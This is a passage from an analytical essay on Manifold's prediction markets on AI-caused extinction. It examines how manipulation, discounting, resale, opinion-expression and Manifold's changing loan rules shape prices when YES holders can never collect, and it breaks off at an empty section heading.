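| 2030 market at 25%, June 2023 | Ṁ30,000 | 33% | 4.5% |
| 2030 market at 5%, early 2025 | Ṁ190,000 | 5.3% | 1.0% |
| 2100 market at 14%, June 2026 | Ṁ61,400 | 16.3% | 0.2% |

At the purchase rate Manifold set in 2024, Ṁ10,000 costs ten dollars. A user could therefore spend ten dollars to hold Dillard's market at 14% until opponents were willing to spend sixty. The critic's accusation is unproven, but almost any determined user could afford to do what it describes.

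### What happened when economists moved 817 prices

Rasooly and Rozzi tested how long price changes caused by arbitrary trades last on Manifold. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they randomly assigned 817 yes/no markets to three groups. They bought YES in one group until the price had risen by five percentage points, bought NO in another until it had fallen by five, and left the third alone. Their trades contained no information about the questions, so a well-functioning market should have reversed the price changes.

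Other traders undid less than half of the effect in two months:

| Time since the trade | Gap between the pushed-up and pushed-down markets | Share of the push undone |
|---|---|---|
| At once | about 10 points | – |
| 1 week | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

The 60-day figure includes 46 markets that had already resolved, where the push could no longer matter. Without them, traders had undone 41%. The economists skipped any market that would have cost more than Ṁ200 (two dollars at the time) to move by five points.

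They also built a simulation that helps explain why prices didn't go all the way back. Eleven traders have Ṁ100 each and hold beliefs spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and an outsider pushes the price from 50% to 55%. The traders adjust their holdings because NO is now slightly more attractive and YES slightly less. But they have limited mana and dislike risk, so they stop after undoing about 40% of the push. A larger group would undo more of it, and a price is hardest to move when everybody agreed on it beforehand. Traders would undo less if they took the new price as a sign that somebody knew something, and none of it if they adopted the market's price as their own belief.

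The real markets followed a similar pattern. Prices went back by 33% in a week in markets with an above-median number of traders, compared with 17% elsewhere. They went back by about half in markets with more trading the previous day, compared with 19% in quieter ones. A duplicate question on Metaculus also seemed to help (47% against 23%), presumably because traders had another estimate to look at. Only the difference for recent trading was significant at the 5% level, and busy markets may differ from quiet ones in other ways.

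On these measures, the price in Dillard's market should be hard to move, but it may be easier than they suggest. The market has had 814 traders, while the average market in the experiment had 27 and the largest had 300. That figure counts everyone who has ever traded there, and many of them may have bought a few shares years ago and never looked at it again. Recent activity mattered more in the experiment than the total number of traders. Metaculus also has a similar question with a much lower forecast, so whatever pulls Manifold's prices towards Metaculus on other subjects has not worked here. Traders also disagree about extinction far more than about most things, and in the simulation such disagreement makes a price easier to move.

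Rasooly and Rozzi deliberately left out markets like this one, using only questions that would resolve by the end of 2025. They remarked that very long-run markets, such as those resolving in 2030, might be easier to manipulate. In the markets they did use, a trader who corrected the price would wait about two years at most for payment, so the results probably understate how long the effect of a manipulative trade would last in the extinction markets.

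The economists repeated the experiment with real money on 110 of Manifold's sweepcash markets between December 2024 and February 2025, pushing each price by four points. Prices again recovered only partly during the week they watched. The recovery may have been faster than in the mana markets, but the sample was too small to be sure, and Manifold shut down the sweepcash markets before all the data came in.

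### Whether a manipulator attracts opponents

The economists Robin Hanson and Ryan Oprea argued in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (2009) that a trader who tries to manipulate a price can often make it more accurate. A manipulator is willing to lose money to get the price they want, and that money goes to whoever trades against them. This makes it more profitable to know the truth, so other people do more research and bet more. In their model, traders know that a manipulator may be present but are unsure which price the manipulator wants. Greater uncertainty about that target can make the price more accurate on average, because it raises the reward for being well informed.

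Manifold's users respond to rewards. When the company announced the devaluation in April 2024, the number of donations to the most popular fund rose more than a hundredfold within a week. So if someone has been holding the price of an extinction market too high, other users should bet against them as long as the profit is good enough.

In the 2100 market, correcting a manipulated price isn't worthwhile, because the return of 0.2% a year is less than Scrooge McDuck and other traders can earn elsewhere. Trading fees reduce the incentive further. In 2024 they came to about 3.5% on a trade at a price of 50%, and a Manifold user estimated that they could leave a price up to 1.8 points off in either direction without anyone having a reason to correct it. Traders who bet against a manipulator could win the mana the manipulator is prepared to lose, but hardly anyone alive today will collect it in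 2100.

A sceptic doesn't have to wait until the deadline, though. Someone who bought NO in Randall's market at Ṁ0.75 in June 2023 could have sold it for Ṁ0.95 in early 2025, a profit of 27% in about twenty months, or 15% a year. This is the best evidence that Hanson and Oprea's argument can work for an extinction market. But the profit depended on other people pushing the YES price down by selling YES or buying NO, so each sceptic would prefer the others to trade first. If a large trader had held the price at 25%, the early sceptics would have earned only the 4.5% a year in the table above.

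Opponents also need something to be well informed about. Smart and colleagues simulated an election market in which a rich trader with a mistaken view bets against a crowd of ordinary ones. At every step, each trader receives a noisy reading of the true state of public opinion and revises their estimate *V* as follows:

$$V_{t+1} = (1-s)(M_t - b) + s\,V_t$$

*M* is the new reading, *b* is the trader's personal bias, and *s* is stubbornness, the weight they give to what they already thought. The rich trader could shift the price in proportion to their share of the money in the market, but the shift faded as the other traders learned. It lasted longer when those traders learned slowly or followed the market price instead of their own information.

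In the formula, the speed at which errors shrink depends heavily on the readings. For a trader with no bias, the average error is multiplied by *s* at each step. At 0.3, the average in the simulation, one reading removes 70% of the error. At 0.95, it takes about 14 readings to remove half. Election bettors get similar readings from opinion polls. Traders on AI extinction get arguments, news about AI systems and one another's prices, and they disagree about what the news implies. A year without extinction is a kind of reading, but it is very weak evidence about the decades up to 2100. These traders are probably at the slow end of the simulation, where a rich trader's influence lasts longest.

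Hanson and Oprea's argument fails more completely when the price is too low. Suppose a large trader buys NO until Dillard's market stands at 2%, and well-informed people believe the true chance is 14%. On an ordinary question they would buy YES, since a share costing Ṁ0.02 would be worth Ṁ0.14 on average. Here, the YES shares would never pay them anything. They could profit by selling at a higher price, but the buyer would face the same problem. The manipulator, whose losses were supposed to pay for everyone's research, will most likely make a small profit.

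The critic on the Effective Altruism Forum noted that anyone can predict extinction on Metaculus for free, while someone who bets on it on Manifold loses the use of their mana, even with perfect foresight. So the only people who will push a low price back up are those hoping for a quick resale and those willing to lose mana to register an opinion. The critic accused the rich YES holders of doing the latter.

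## What the price should be when YES holders cannot collect

Suppose a YES share costs Ṁ0.14 in a market on extinction before 2030. Two traders each have Ṁ0.86 to spare, enough for one NO share. One thinks the chance of extinction is 1%, and the other thinks it is 90%. Both will hold whatever they buy until the deadline.

| | Buy one NO share | Keep the Ṁ0.86 | Buy one YES share, keep the other Ṁ0.72 |
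|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity survives | Ṁ1 | Ṁ0.86 | Ṁ0.72 |
| AI kills everyone | Nothing the trader can use | Nothing the trader can use | Nothing the trader can use |

Traders disagree about how likely extinction is, but their choice makes no difference if it happens, and NO always does best if humanity survives. So even a trader who expects extinction should buy NO. If everyone reasoned like this, they would push the price of YES almost to zero, whatever they believed about AI.

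*Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with*, a LessWrong post, derives a general rule by treating extinction as if it cancelled the bet and returned the stake. A share in some event *E* that costs *c* then breaks even when

$$c = \Pr(E \text{ and survival}) + c\,\Pr(\text{extinction})$$

and solving for *c* gives

$$c = \Pr(E \mid \text{survival})$$

The post illustrates this with a die. A share pays $1 if the die lands on 4, 5 or 6, but a 1 may cancel the bet. Three of the five other faces win, so the share is worth $0.60 instead of $0.50. For most real questions the correction is tiny. The post estimates that a nine-cent share in a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which might slow AI down, should cost 9.27 cents. But if *E* is extinction, its probability given survival is zero, so the break-even price is also zero.

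The post concedes that death doesn't give anyone their stake back. A trader loses the use of the mana on the day of the bet and might have enjoyed it before the end, so beliefs about extinction can still affect what some traders will pay. If the pessimist would otherwise have had some fun with the mana this year, a NO share with a 10% chance of paying is worth at most Ṁ0.10 to them, and they won't buy it for more. The trader who puts extinction at 1% would still pay up to Ṁ0.99. The YES price therefore still falls, but towards the estimate of the most confident sceptics with mana to spend rather than an average.

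### The cost of waiting

So far the NO buyers have been perfectly patient. A NO share costs 1 − *c* today and pays Ṁ1 after *T* years. If the buyer can earn a yearly return *r* elsewhere, the same mana would grow to (1 − *c*)e^(*rT*) in that time. Buying NO makes sense only if this comes to less than Ṁ1, which requires

$$c > 1 - e^{-rT}$$

In early December 2026 about 3.1 years remain before 2030 and 73.1 before 2100.

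| Yearly return the NO buyer requires | Lowest YES price at which they buy NO, 2030 market | Same, 2100 market |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 52% |
| 2% | 6% | 77% |
| 5% | 14% | 97% |
| 15% | 37% | over 99.9% |

A trader who is certain that AI will never kill anyone, but wants a return of 5% a year, won't buy NO in the 2100 market until YES costs more than Ṁ0.97. If Dillard's market stayed at 14%, that trader would wait until around the end of 2096 to buy NO.

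Below the threshold, correcting the price earns traders too little to be worth doing, so any price in that range can last. Page and Clemen (2013) described a similar effect on ordinary questions in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, which found that unlikely events are overpriced when the deadline is far away. In their model, traders who roughly agree with the price stay out because the small profit they expect isn't worth the wait, which leaves a zone of inactivity around what people believe. For extinction, the zone starts at zero, and for a 2100 deadline it covers most of the scale even if traders require a return of only 2%.

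The most direct measurement of the return that traders demand comes from Polymarket, where they bet real money. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, model a price as the probability multiplied by a discount for delay:

$$\text{price} = \text{probability} \times e^{-rT}$$

When an outcome is nearly certain, most of the gap between its price and $1 must be a discount for the wait until payout. Gebele and Matthes therefore looked for markets in which one side had stayed at or above 90 cents for a week and never sharply reversed. Their example is a market on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025, where NO traded at around 96 cents for months. They estimated an average required return of 3.1%, 4.4% or 6.9% a year, depending on how strictly they selected the markets. Near-certain outcomes tend to look more underpriced the longer their markets have to run, and correcting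 prices for the required return removed between 48% and 88% of this tendency.

Some doubt remains even at 96 cents, so these estimates are probably a little high. They also come from contracts that ran for months, and nobody knows what return people would demand over 73 years.

Mana differs from dollars too, because nobody can put it into government bonds. The alternative to an extinction market is another Manifold market, and good traders do much better than 5% there. *Problems with Manifold's Loan System*, a post by a critic of the site's lending rules, makes the same point about skilled bettors. But it also reports that a huge amount of mana sits unused in the accounts of very rich users, some of whom have left and some of whom can't find enough good bets. An active user in that position gives up very little by buying NO and could push an extinction price down almost for free. The threshold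 is therefore different for each trader, and a single rich, bored sceptic might be enough to break it. (Manifold's loans also lower the threshold by returning part of the stake early, although the post argues that they can't remove it unless they return the whole stake at once.)

Most of the recorded prices are below the threshold. In June 2023, a trader who wanted 5% a year would have bought NO in the 2030 market only if the price was above 28%, and it was 25%. In early 2025 the threshold was about 22%, but Randall's market stood at 5%. Anyone who bought NO at that price and planned to hold it was accepting a return of about 1% a year, so the formula gives at best an upper limit on the price.

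### Why anyone holds the other side

Waiting explains why sceptics don't push the price down, but not why the price was above zero to begin with. A market can have a positive price without any YES buyers, because it opens well above zero and stays there until somebody trades. That could explain the price of a neglected market, but not of one as busy as Dillard's.

On ordinary questions, the upward push comes from unequal stakes. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) summarises a 2012 model by the economist Werner Antweiler in which, at a price of *c*, a YES buyer stakes *c* and a NO buyer stakes 1 − *c*. At a price of 14%, a trader who thinks YES is two points too cheap expects to make 14% on the stake, while one who thinks it is two points too expensive expects to make only 2.3% by buying NO. When the deadline is distant, traders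 who think YES is too cheap still find the bet worthwhile and those who think it is too expensive drop out, so low prices drift up.

Maresca tested how large this effect is by having language models trade against one another on events whose true probability was known. Some markets closed in four days and others in two years. With the longer wait, the traders put 17% of their wealth into the market instead of 75%, but the average bias was 0.72 percentage points. Antweiler's model would have predicted about six points, and Page and Clemen's data from Intrade, a defunct real-money exchange, had suggested between five and eleven.

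If waiting alone has so little effect, impatience can't explain a price of 14%. Language models may trade more rationally than people, and two years is much shorter than 73, but there is also a more basic reason why impatience can't explain it. Antweiler's YES buyers expect to profit at the deadline, and that expectation raises the price of ordinary long shots. Nobody who holds YES to the end of an extinction market can expect a profit, so buyers must have some other reason to buy.

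### Buying YES to sell it later

A trader who buys YES at 14% and sells at 20% after alarming news makes a 43% profit without waiting for the deadline.

Game theorists' standard answer is that the price should always be zero. On the last day before the deadline, a YES share is worthless to its owner, so nobody should buy one. On the day before that, a buyer would know that nobody will want the share the next day, so nobody should buy then either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier day.

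This reasoning works only if every trader follows it and trusts everyone else to follow it. That might be a reasonable assumption in a market that closes next month. But if the deadline is 2100, a YES buyer needs only one person to resell to in the next few years, who either hasn't thought it through or suspects that someone else hasn't.

There is also a kind of buyer whom the argument overlooks. NO holders sometimes want their mana back before the deadline, and on Manifold a YES share and a NO share together are worth Ṁ1 immediately. Somebody who already owns NO can therefore buy YES to get out. If they demand a yearly return *r* and the deadline is *T* years away, the NO share is worth e^(−*rT*) to them, so they would pay up to

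$$1 - e^{-rT}$$

for the YES share that releases their mana. This is the same quantity as the waiting threshold. Two years before the deadline it comes to about Ṁ0.10 for someone who wants 5% a year, and Ṁ0.26 for someone who has found bets that pay 15%. Such buyers can fully understand that extinction will never pay them anything, and may think it impossible.

*Will Jesus Christ return in an election year*, a LessWrong post from 2025, uses this idea to explain why people were buying YES at 3% in Polymarket's market on the Second Coming. Selling YES to them could have earned more than $13,000, but only by locking up over a million dollars until the end of the year. The post suggests that the buyers expected NO holders to need cash later, when more interesting markets opened. Something similar had happened in the 2024 US election. Almost nobody expected Kamala Harris to win safe Republican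 states such as Kentucky, and in late October YES traded at about 0.3% in those markets. On election day the price rose to about 1.5% because NO holders badly needed money to bet on closer races. Anyone who had bought YES a week earlier could sell for five times what they had paid.

Commenters on the post offered both support for the theory and a good objection. One reported that Semiotic Rivalry, a top Manifold trader, knew the biggest YES holders and said the theory was part of the explanation and the rest was the rewards Polymarket pays for posting offers. Another recalled that traders on an older play-money site had proposed the same trick in 1998 and that some of them profited from it in 2002.

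The objection was that YES loses value as time passes. If NO holders keep demanding 5% a year, the most they would pay for YES in the 2030 market falls from 14% in December 2026 to 10% a year later, 5% the year after that, and less than half a percent in the last month. A speculator makes money only if rising demand for mana raises the price of YES faster than the passage of time lowers it. This is a serious problem in the 2030 market but hardly matters in the 2100 one, where a year's wait lowers that maximum from 97.4% to 97.3%.

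According to Gizmodo's *Checking in on Polymarket* (2026), Polymarket added a market on whether the price of its existing market on Christ returning before 2027 would exceed 5% by 17 February 2026. People who bet YES in the new market then had a reason to buy YES in the original one, where the price rose from around 3% to 4.7% even though nothing had happened to change anyone's view of the Second Coming. Any Manifold user could create the same incentive by posting a question about the price of an extinction market.

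A resale price therefore reflects what traders expect other traders to pay. It could still carry some information about AI if those buyers respond to evidence. But each YES share a speculator sells must eventually end up with a NO holder who wants to leave, the market maker, or someone who doesn't mind losing the mana.

### Buying YES to register a view

People often spend small amounts of money to express opinions, and doing so on Manifold is cheap. At the purchase rate Manifold set in 2024, a thousand YES shares priced at Ṁ0.14 cost 14 cents in total. A person who believes that AI will probably kill everyone may be willing to pay far more than that to move the displayed probability a little closer to what they believe is the truth.

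The commenter on *AI Doom Markets* who called such markets mana-weighted polls was discussing a different one, "If AI kills everyone, how will it do it?" The description fits that market. No answer can ever pay a living trader, so people can buy shares only to resell them or to express an opinion. When the list appeared, the leading answer was a gradual takeover of resources, ahead of an engineered pandemic. Dillard's and Randall's markets are less like polls because NO does pay, which gives sceptics a motive to trade that pessimists lack.

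The strength of that motive depends on the deadline. Assume both markets stand at 14% and traders can earn 5% a year elsewhere. A YES buyer gives up Ṁ0.14 a share in either market, and a NO share costs Ṁ0.86 in either. In the 2030 market, a NO share is worth about Ṁ0.86 today, so a sceptic can vote almost for free. In the 2100 market, it is a right to Ṁ1 in 73 years, which is worth less than Ṁ0.03 today, so the sceptic effectively pays Ṁ0.83 to cast a vote that a pessimist can cancel for Ṁ0.14. If these markets are polls, the 2030 market should lean towards the sceptics and the 2100 market towards the pessimists.

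That fits the prices from early 2025, when Randall's 2030 market traded well below the long-dated ones. But the same gap would appear if traders believed that most of the risk comes after 2030.

### How this differs from an ordinary market

The price on an ordinary question is also an average weighted by mana, under the right assumptions. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, prove this for traders who follow the Kelly criterion, a rule for choosing the bet that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. A trader who thinks the chance is *q* when YES costs *c* should stake this fraction of their wealth:

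$$\frac{q - c}{1 - c}\ \text{on YES if } q > c, \qquad \frac{c - q}{c}\ \text{on NO if } q < c$$

The price settles where the number of YES shares people want equals the number of NO shares. If *w* is each trader's share of the total wealth, this happens at

$$c = \sum_i w_i\,q_i$$

For example, one trader has Ṁ6,000 and thinks the chance is 10%, while another has Ṁ4,000 and thinks it is 40%. The weighted average is 22%. At that price the first trader puts Ṁ3,273 into NO and the second puts Ṁ923 into YES. Each gets about 4,200 shares, so the market balances.

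The proof assumes that nobody is rich enough to move the price, that nobody learns anything from it, and that an auctioneer matches the bets without making a profit. None of these assumptions fully holds on Manifold. The kind of average also depends on what is assumed about traders. *Price Interpretability of Prediction Markets* (2022) shows that with a different attitude to risk, the price settles at a geometric mean of beliefs. If two people put the chance at 1% and 40%, the ordinary average is 20.5%, but the geometric mean is about 8% (after rescaling so that YES and NO add up to one). The economist Charles Manski showed in 2006 that if traders are indifferent to risk, the price reveals only a range in which their average belief lies.

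For extinction the change is much larger. A Kelly bettor who cares only about outcomes in which they can spend their winnings must replace *q* with zero. Under the formula, both traders then stake everything they have on NO, at any price. The market price is still the weighted average of their values of *q*, so it is zero.

The Manifold employee's argument that play money lets traders put honesty ahead of profit in effect puts *q* back into the formula. Traders would then bet on their real beliefs, as if the points still counted after everyone was dead. If all of them did, the price would again be the wealth-weighted average of their beliefs.

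Some traders probably bet according to what they believe, while others trade only for what they can collect. Suppose each group holds half of the mana in a market. The profit-seekers value YES at zero, so (ignoring the cost of waiting) a price of 14% would mean that the truth-seekers put the probability of extinction at 28% on average. If truth-seekers hold all of the mana, the same price means that their average is 14%, and we can't tell from the price which of these is right.

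Truth-seekers also differ from campaigners in when they stop buying, although both lose mana on YES. A truth-seeker who believes the probability is 14% stops when the price reaches 14%, but a campaigner who wants the public to take AI more seriously has no reason to stop at their own estimate.

Even if every trader is honest, repeated extinction markets would move mana away from the more worried traders. When an event doesn't happen, each Kelly bettor's wealth changes by a factor of (1 − *q*)/(1 − *c*). In the example above, the trader who believed 40% drops from Ṁ4,000 to Ṁ3,077, and the other gains the difference. If they bet on the same question again, the price is 19% instead of 22%, though neither has changed their mind. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that this is how market prices come to reflect evidence, because mana shifts in the proportions given by Bayes' rule (the standard formula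 for updating beliefs on evidence). On most questions, YES outcomes correct any overshoot, but people can only ever see an extinction market resolve NO.

Polls can still be informative. In *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) asked traders on geopolitical questions to state their belief each time they placed a trade. When combined using well-tested formulas, the stated beliefs were at least as accurate as the market prices. But a mana-weighted poll weights people's answers by how much they are willing to spend, and campaigners may be willing to spend the most.

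### When a YES holder might still get paid

The argument for a price of zero depends on the assumption that no YES holder could ever use the payout. jack named an exception in the any-cause market, where YES holders could collect as uploaded minds. In the AI markets, they might collect if a creator decided that a few thousand survivors in a wrecked world still counted as humanity being wiped out, or resolved the market wrongly. An AI might also choose to preserve both Manifold and some of its users.

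These cases fit the earlier rule if we count only the outcomes in which somebody gets to use the mana. Let *u* be the chance that the market resolves YES with the holder able to collect, and *s* the same for NO. The break-even price is

$$c = \frac{u}{u + s}$$

A trader who gives extinction a 20% chance, and thinks they could collect in one in twenty of those cases, has *u* at 1% and *s* at 80%. A YES share is then worth about Ṁ0.012. To justify Ṁ0.14, the same trader would have to expect a usable payout in about two thirds of the cases that resolve YES. Someone who gives extinction a 50% chance would need to expect one in about one sixth of them, which is still a high share for outcomes where people have been uploaded and still want play money.

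*Futarchy xrisks and near misses*, an essay on using prediction markets to make policy, argues that collecting isn't the main difficulty with bets on existential risks. Many disasters would leave survivors, and others would unfold slowly, such as a nuclear winter that causes one failure after another. Traders could then see extinction coming and sell YES at a high price before the end. This is a good reason to expect useful prices on large disasters, but a weaker one for the extinction markets, because a trader who sells at 95% while the world is ending wins mana that is of little use.

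The essay argues that the bigger problem is irrationality and the market's weak ability to correct it. That criticism applies well to the 2100 market, where bad forecasters can keep their shares for life.

### What each reading predicts

Commentators on these markets rarely separate the possible explanations, but each one implies something different about how prices should behave.

| What drives the price | Level | Behaviour |
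|---|---|---|
| Payoffs alone | Close to zero at every deadline | News about AI makes no difference |
| Payoffs and the cost of waiting | Anything up to the threshold | The limit for 2030 falls every year, and the limit for 2100 barely moves |
| Resale | Whatever traders expect others to pay | Jumps on alarming news, and rises when traders need mana for other bets |
| Expression | Wherever the most committed spenders stop | Differs between markets with different audiences, and shifts when a rich trader joins or leaves |
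| Truth-seeking | The average belief, weighted by wealth | Prices on related questions agree with one another |

The recorded prices rule out the first row. No extinction market on record has been near zero, and Randall's fell twenty points in under two years.

They also count against the pure version of the last row, in which people trade only to be accurate. Such traders should not have priced extinction from any cause below extinction from AI, as Manifold's users did in 2023. The gap between Randall's and Yudkowsky's 2030 markets fits poorly even with the employee's more modest claim that the price roughly reflected users' beliefs, because two such different prices can't both represent the same population. They could represent two different audiences, as we would expect if the markets worked like polls.

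Scrooge McDuck remarked that extinction markets trade like opinion polls. YES holders can't win and NO holders have better uses for their mana, so the price reflects the views of whoever feels like voting. This explanation combines the cost of waiting with the wish to express an opinion. It is probably the best short description of the 2100 market, where almost any price is stable, but it fits the 2030 market less well. By December 2026, a sceptic who wants a 5% annual return has a reason to buy NO whenever the market's probability is above 14%. That limit will keep falling, which narrows the range in which opinion can set the price.

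The reader who objected to Randall's market also doubted that its price could represent even the average belief of its traders. The theory largely supports this doubt for 2100, because traders with the same beliefs could leave the price at 5% or at 50%, depending on who bought first and who took the trouble to respond.

Resale is the hardest explanation to test, because a jump after bad news looks the same whether traders became more worried themselves or expected others to. If extinction market prices rose in the week of a big election, without any news about AI, and fell back afterwards, that would be good evidence that NO holders were closing their positions, as they did in Kentucky.

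The cost of waiting is easier to isolate because Manifold can change it without changing anyone's opinion of AI. If that cost affects prices, making NO shares cheaper to hold should lower the price of YES even if nobody has become more optimistic.

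## How Manifold's loans change the bet

Manifold lends traders part of their stake back before a market resolves. A loan lets NO holders keep their bet for years with less play money tied up, but YES holders, who are betting on extinction, can borrow on the same terms. Since 2022 the site has introduced, abolished, restored and rewritten its loans, for reasons unrelated to AI.

### How a daily loan works

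Each day, a trader can borrow a small percentage of the mana they still have in a bet. A version of Manifold's FAQ from before the 2024 changes explains this with a daily rate of 2%. A trader who bets Ṁ1,000 receives Ṁ20 the next day. That leaves Ṁ980 in the bet, so the next loan is Ṁ19.60, and the loans keep shrinking. The trader can spend the borrowed mana on other markets. Manifold charges no interest and collects the debt when the market resolves or the trader sells the shares.

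At 1% a day, the share of the stake that has come back after *t* days is

$$1 - 0.99^{t}$$

Manifold lends traders back half the mana they spend on shares after 69 days and 97% after a year. Someone who buys shares in a market that resolves in 2100 then owes that mana to Manifold for the next seven decades.

In *Manifold should lean into the loans system and improve it* (2026), Manifold trader Evan Daniel suggests calling the 1% a speed, because it measures only how fast the mana comes back. The figure is easy to mistake for an interest rate.

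These loans favour long bets. A trader who moves the same mana into a new one-week market every Monday never has more than 7% of it on loan, because each resolution cancels the debt and lending starts again, while a trader in a 2100 market keeps the loan for life. According to the old FAQ, the loans were meant to make it worthwhile to bet on questions that would take months or years to resolve.

The current version of the loans may return mana faster. In January 2026 a user called travis had a position worth Ṁ2,090 with Ṁ142 already borrowed against it, and the day's loan added Ṁ21. That is 1% of the whole position, including the part already borrowed against, so at that pace the entire stake would come back in 100 days. Another user, Eliza, asked whether someone could put mana into a fifty-year market and have it all back "forever" after 100 days, and was told yes, up to a cap.

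### How the rules changed

The idea for the loans came from Scott Alexander's *Play Money And Reputation Systems* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022). Alexander had found a Manifold market that gave a wrestler a 9% chance of becoming president, though he had no political experience and hadn't said he was running. Alexander thought this was obviously too high, but a bet of Ṁ1,000 against it would have earned only Ṁ35 in two and a half years. He proposed that Manifold lend every user Ṁ10 in each market, interest-free, to use only in that market. If all of the site's roughly two hundred users took the loan and bet NO, the price would fall to about 1%.

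This plan would have given everyone the same small loan, whatever their wealth. On an extinction market, it would have worked a little like one vote per person. The later schemes lent in proportion to what people had already bet, so most of the mana went to those who had bet the most.

According to Manifold's *Bounties* (2022), a list of rewards for helpful users, the company paid Alexander Ṁ5,000 for the idea that March. In August, Manifold (2022) published the code for a second version, which James Grugett named "Loans2". It returned part of each stake every Monday. The payments later became daily. One user remembers a rate of 4% "a long time ago", which would return half the stake in 17 days. At the 2% rate in the old FAQ, that would take 34 days.

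| Date | What traders could borrow |
|---|---|
| Early to mid 2022 | A first scheme, whose code Manifold removed in August |
| August 2022 | Part of each stake, returned weekly |
| Later, until April 2024 | Part of each stake, returned daily (2% in the old FAQ) |
| From May 2024 | Nothing |
| By about mid-2025 | Daily loans again, at 1.5% before January 2026 |
| Start of January 2026 | Daily loans at 1% |
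| 10 January 2026 | Margin loans at 0.03% interest a day, in place of new free loans |
| Later in January 2026 | Free 1% loans restored, with margin loans for subscribers |
| April 2026 | Free loans of 1% to 3% a day, depending on membership, with margin loans for subscribers |

Manifold abolished loans in 2024 and announced the change together with its plan for cash prizes. It is less clear when loans came back, but a trader called AnonUser reported taking them every day since about mid-2025.

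Manifold's *New financial system* (2026), a post the company kept editing as its plans changed, describes that January's overhaul. Manifold introduced margin loans, which users could request at any time, for up to 10% of their net worth a day. The loans charged 0.03% interest a day, which compounds to 11.6% a year. Manifold initially capped each user's total debt at 50% of net worth, then raised the cap to 100%. It capped loans on any single market at 5%.

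To make up for the loss of free loans, Manifold also began paying 5% a year on open positions, in the form of extra shares. A trader who put Ṁ100 on YES at 50% and won a year later would collect Ṁ210 instead of Ṁ200. A trader who lost would get nothing, since the extra shares would be worthless too.

The interest payments soon ended. Manifold explained that users had created fake markets to collect them, that the restored daily loans made them less necessary, and that the same amount of new mana would attract more activity if spent on something else. Margin loans then moved behind a monthly subscription. One user complained that novices had first learned to click the loan button whenever they could, then never to click it, and wanted to know which was right now. (The free one was good again.)

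### What a loan does for NO

Without loans, someone who is certain that AI will never kill everyone and wants a 5% annual return buys NO only if YES costs more than Ṁ0.14 in the 2030 market or Ṁ0.97 in the 2100 market.

With a 1% daily loan, the stake comes back after an average of 100 days. Waiting 100 days at 5% a year costs about 1.35% of the stake, however distant the deadline is. The repayment at the end costs the sceptic nothing extra, because the winning share covers it. The remaining problem is that the profit still arrives only at the deadline. If YES costs *c*, the deadline is *T* years away and *a* is the cost of waiting for the loans, buying NO pays when

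$$c\,e^{-rT} > (1-c)\,a$$

The left side is today's value of the profit, and the right side is what the sceptic loses by waiting for the stake. At a YES price of 14%, the stake is Ṁ0.86 and the wait costs Ṁ0.012 in either market. The profit of Ṁ0.14 is worth Ṁ0.12 today if it is paid in 2030 and less than Ṁ0.004 if it is paid in 2100. So the sceptic should buy NO in the 2030 market but not in the 2100 market.

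This table shows the lowest YES price at which NO is worth buying, with and without the loan, in early December 2026:

| Yearly return required | 2030, no loan | 2030, daily loan | 2100, no loan | 2100, daily loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 0.3% | 52% | 0.6% |
| 2% | 6% | 0.6% | 77% | 2.3% |
| 5% | 14% | 1.6% | 97% | 34% |
| 15% | 37% | 6% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Loans almost eliminate waiting as an explanation for a high price in the 2030 market. In the 2100 market, their effect depends on how patient the sceptic is. At the 14% price that Accrue recorded for Dillard's market in June, NO would attract anyone content with a return below about 3.8% a year, compared with 0.2% without loans. Loans don't help a trader who can earn 15% a year elsewhere, because a profit 73 years away is worth practically nothing to them. If the faster schedule that travis observed applies, the thresholds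 for a sceptic who can earn 5% a year elsewhere fall further, to 0.8% for 2030 and 21% for 2100.

Loans also give pessimists a stronger reason to bet against their own beliefs. Without loans, someone who thinks extinction is 90% likely and wants to enjoy their mana before then won't pay more than Ṁ0.10 for a NO share. With a daily loan, they get the stake back within months and repay it only if humanity survives, in which case they win the bet. If they require a 5% annual return and expect the catastrophe close to 2030, they should be willing to pay up to Ṁ0.86. If traders cared only about their balances, loans would therefore push the market probability even closer to zero.

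### What a loan does for YES

A YES buyer who holds to the deadline loses the stake if humanity survives. The loan only delays that loss. The buyer gets the mana back over the first year, uses it for other bets, and has to repay it at resolution, when the shares are worthless.

Loans help more in markets with later deadlines. At a required return of 5%, losing Ṁ1 in the 2030 market costs about Ṁ0.87 in today's terms, because the repayment is only three years away. In the 2100 market it costs about Ṁ0.04. A person who wants to state publicly that AI will probably kill everyone can therefore hold 25 times as many YES shares in the 2100 market for the same cost as without a loan.

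Few of today's traders will be alive when the repayment is due. Until then, Manifold deducts the loan from their displayed net worth, but for traders who don't care about that number, the only real drawback is waiting to get their stake back.

It is easier to compare the two sides by looking at one share of each. Suppose both markets stand at 14% and humanity survives. In present value, with a required return of 5%, the buyers gain or lose the following amounts per share:

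| | 2030, no loan | 2030, daily loan | 2100, no loan | 2100, daily loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NO buyer | loses Ṁ0.004 | gains Ṁ0.108 | loses Ṁ0.83 | loses Ṁ0.008 |
| YES buyer | loses Ṁ0.14 | loses Ṁ0.12 | loses Ṁ0.14 | loses Ṁ0.006 |

If people use these markets to register opinions, loans make the 2100 market a much cheaper and fairer poll. Without loans, offsetting a pessimist's share costs a sceptic about six times what the share costs the pessimist, but loans make the two costs nearly equal. In the 2030 market, loans take the sceptic from breaking even to making a good profit, while the pessimist still pays almost full price.

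A loan can also discourage YES holders from selling after the price has fallen. For example, a trader could have bought YES in the 2030 market at Ṁ0.25 in June 2023 and borrowed back the whole stake. When the price reached Ṁ0.05, selling would have brought in Ṁ0.05 per share but triggered a repayment of Ṁ0.25, so the trader would have had to find another Ṁ0.20 for each share sold. Holding the shares postpones the repayment until 2030. In January 2026 travis described being in this position on several markets, and was still receiving new loans on them. Selling would push the price down, so traders who hold for this reason keep it higher, whether or not they still believe in the bet.

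### How the caps weaken both effects

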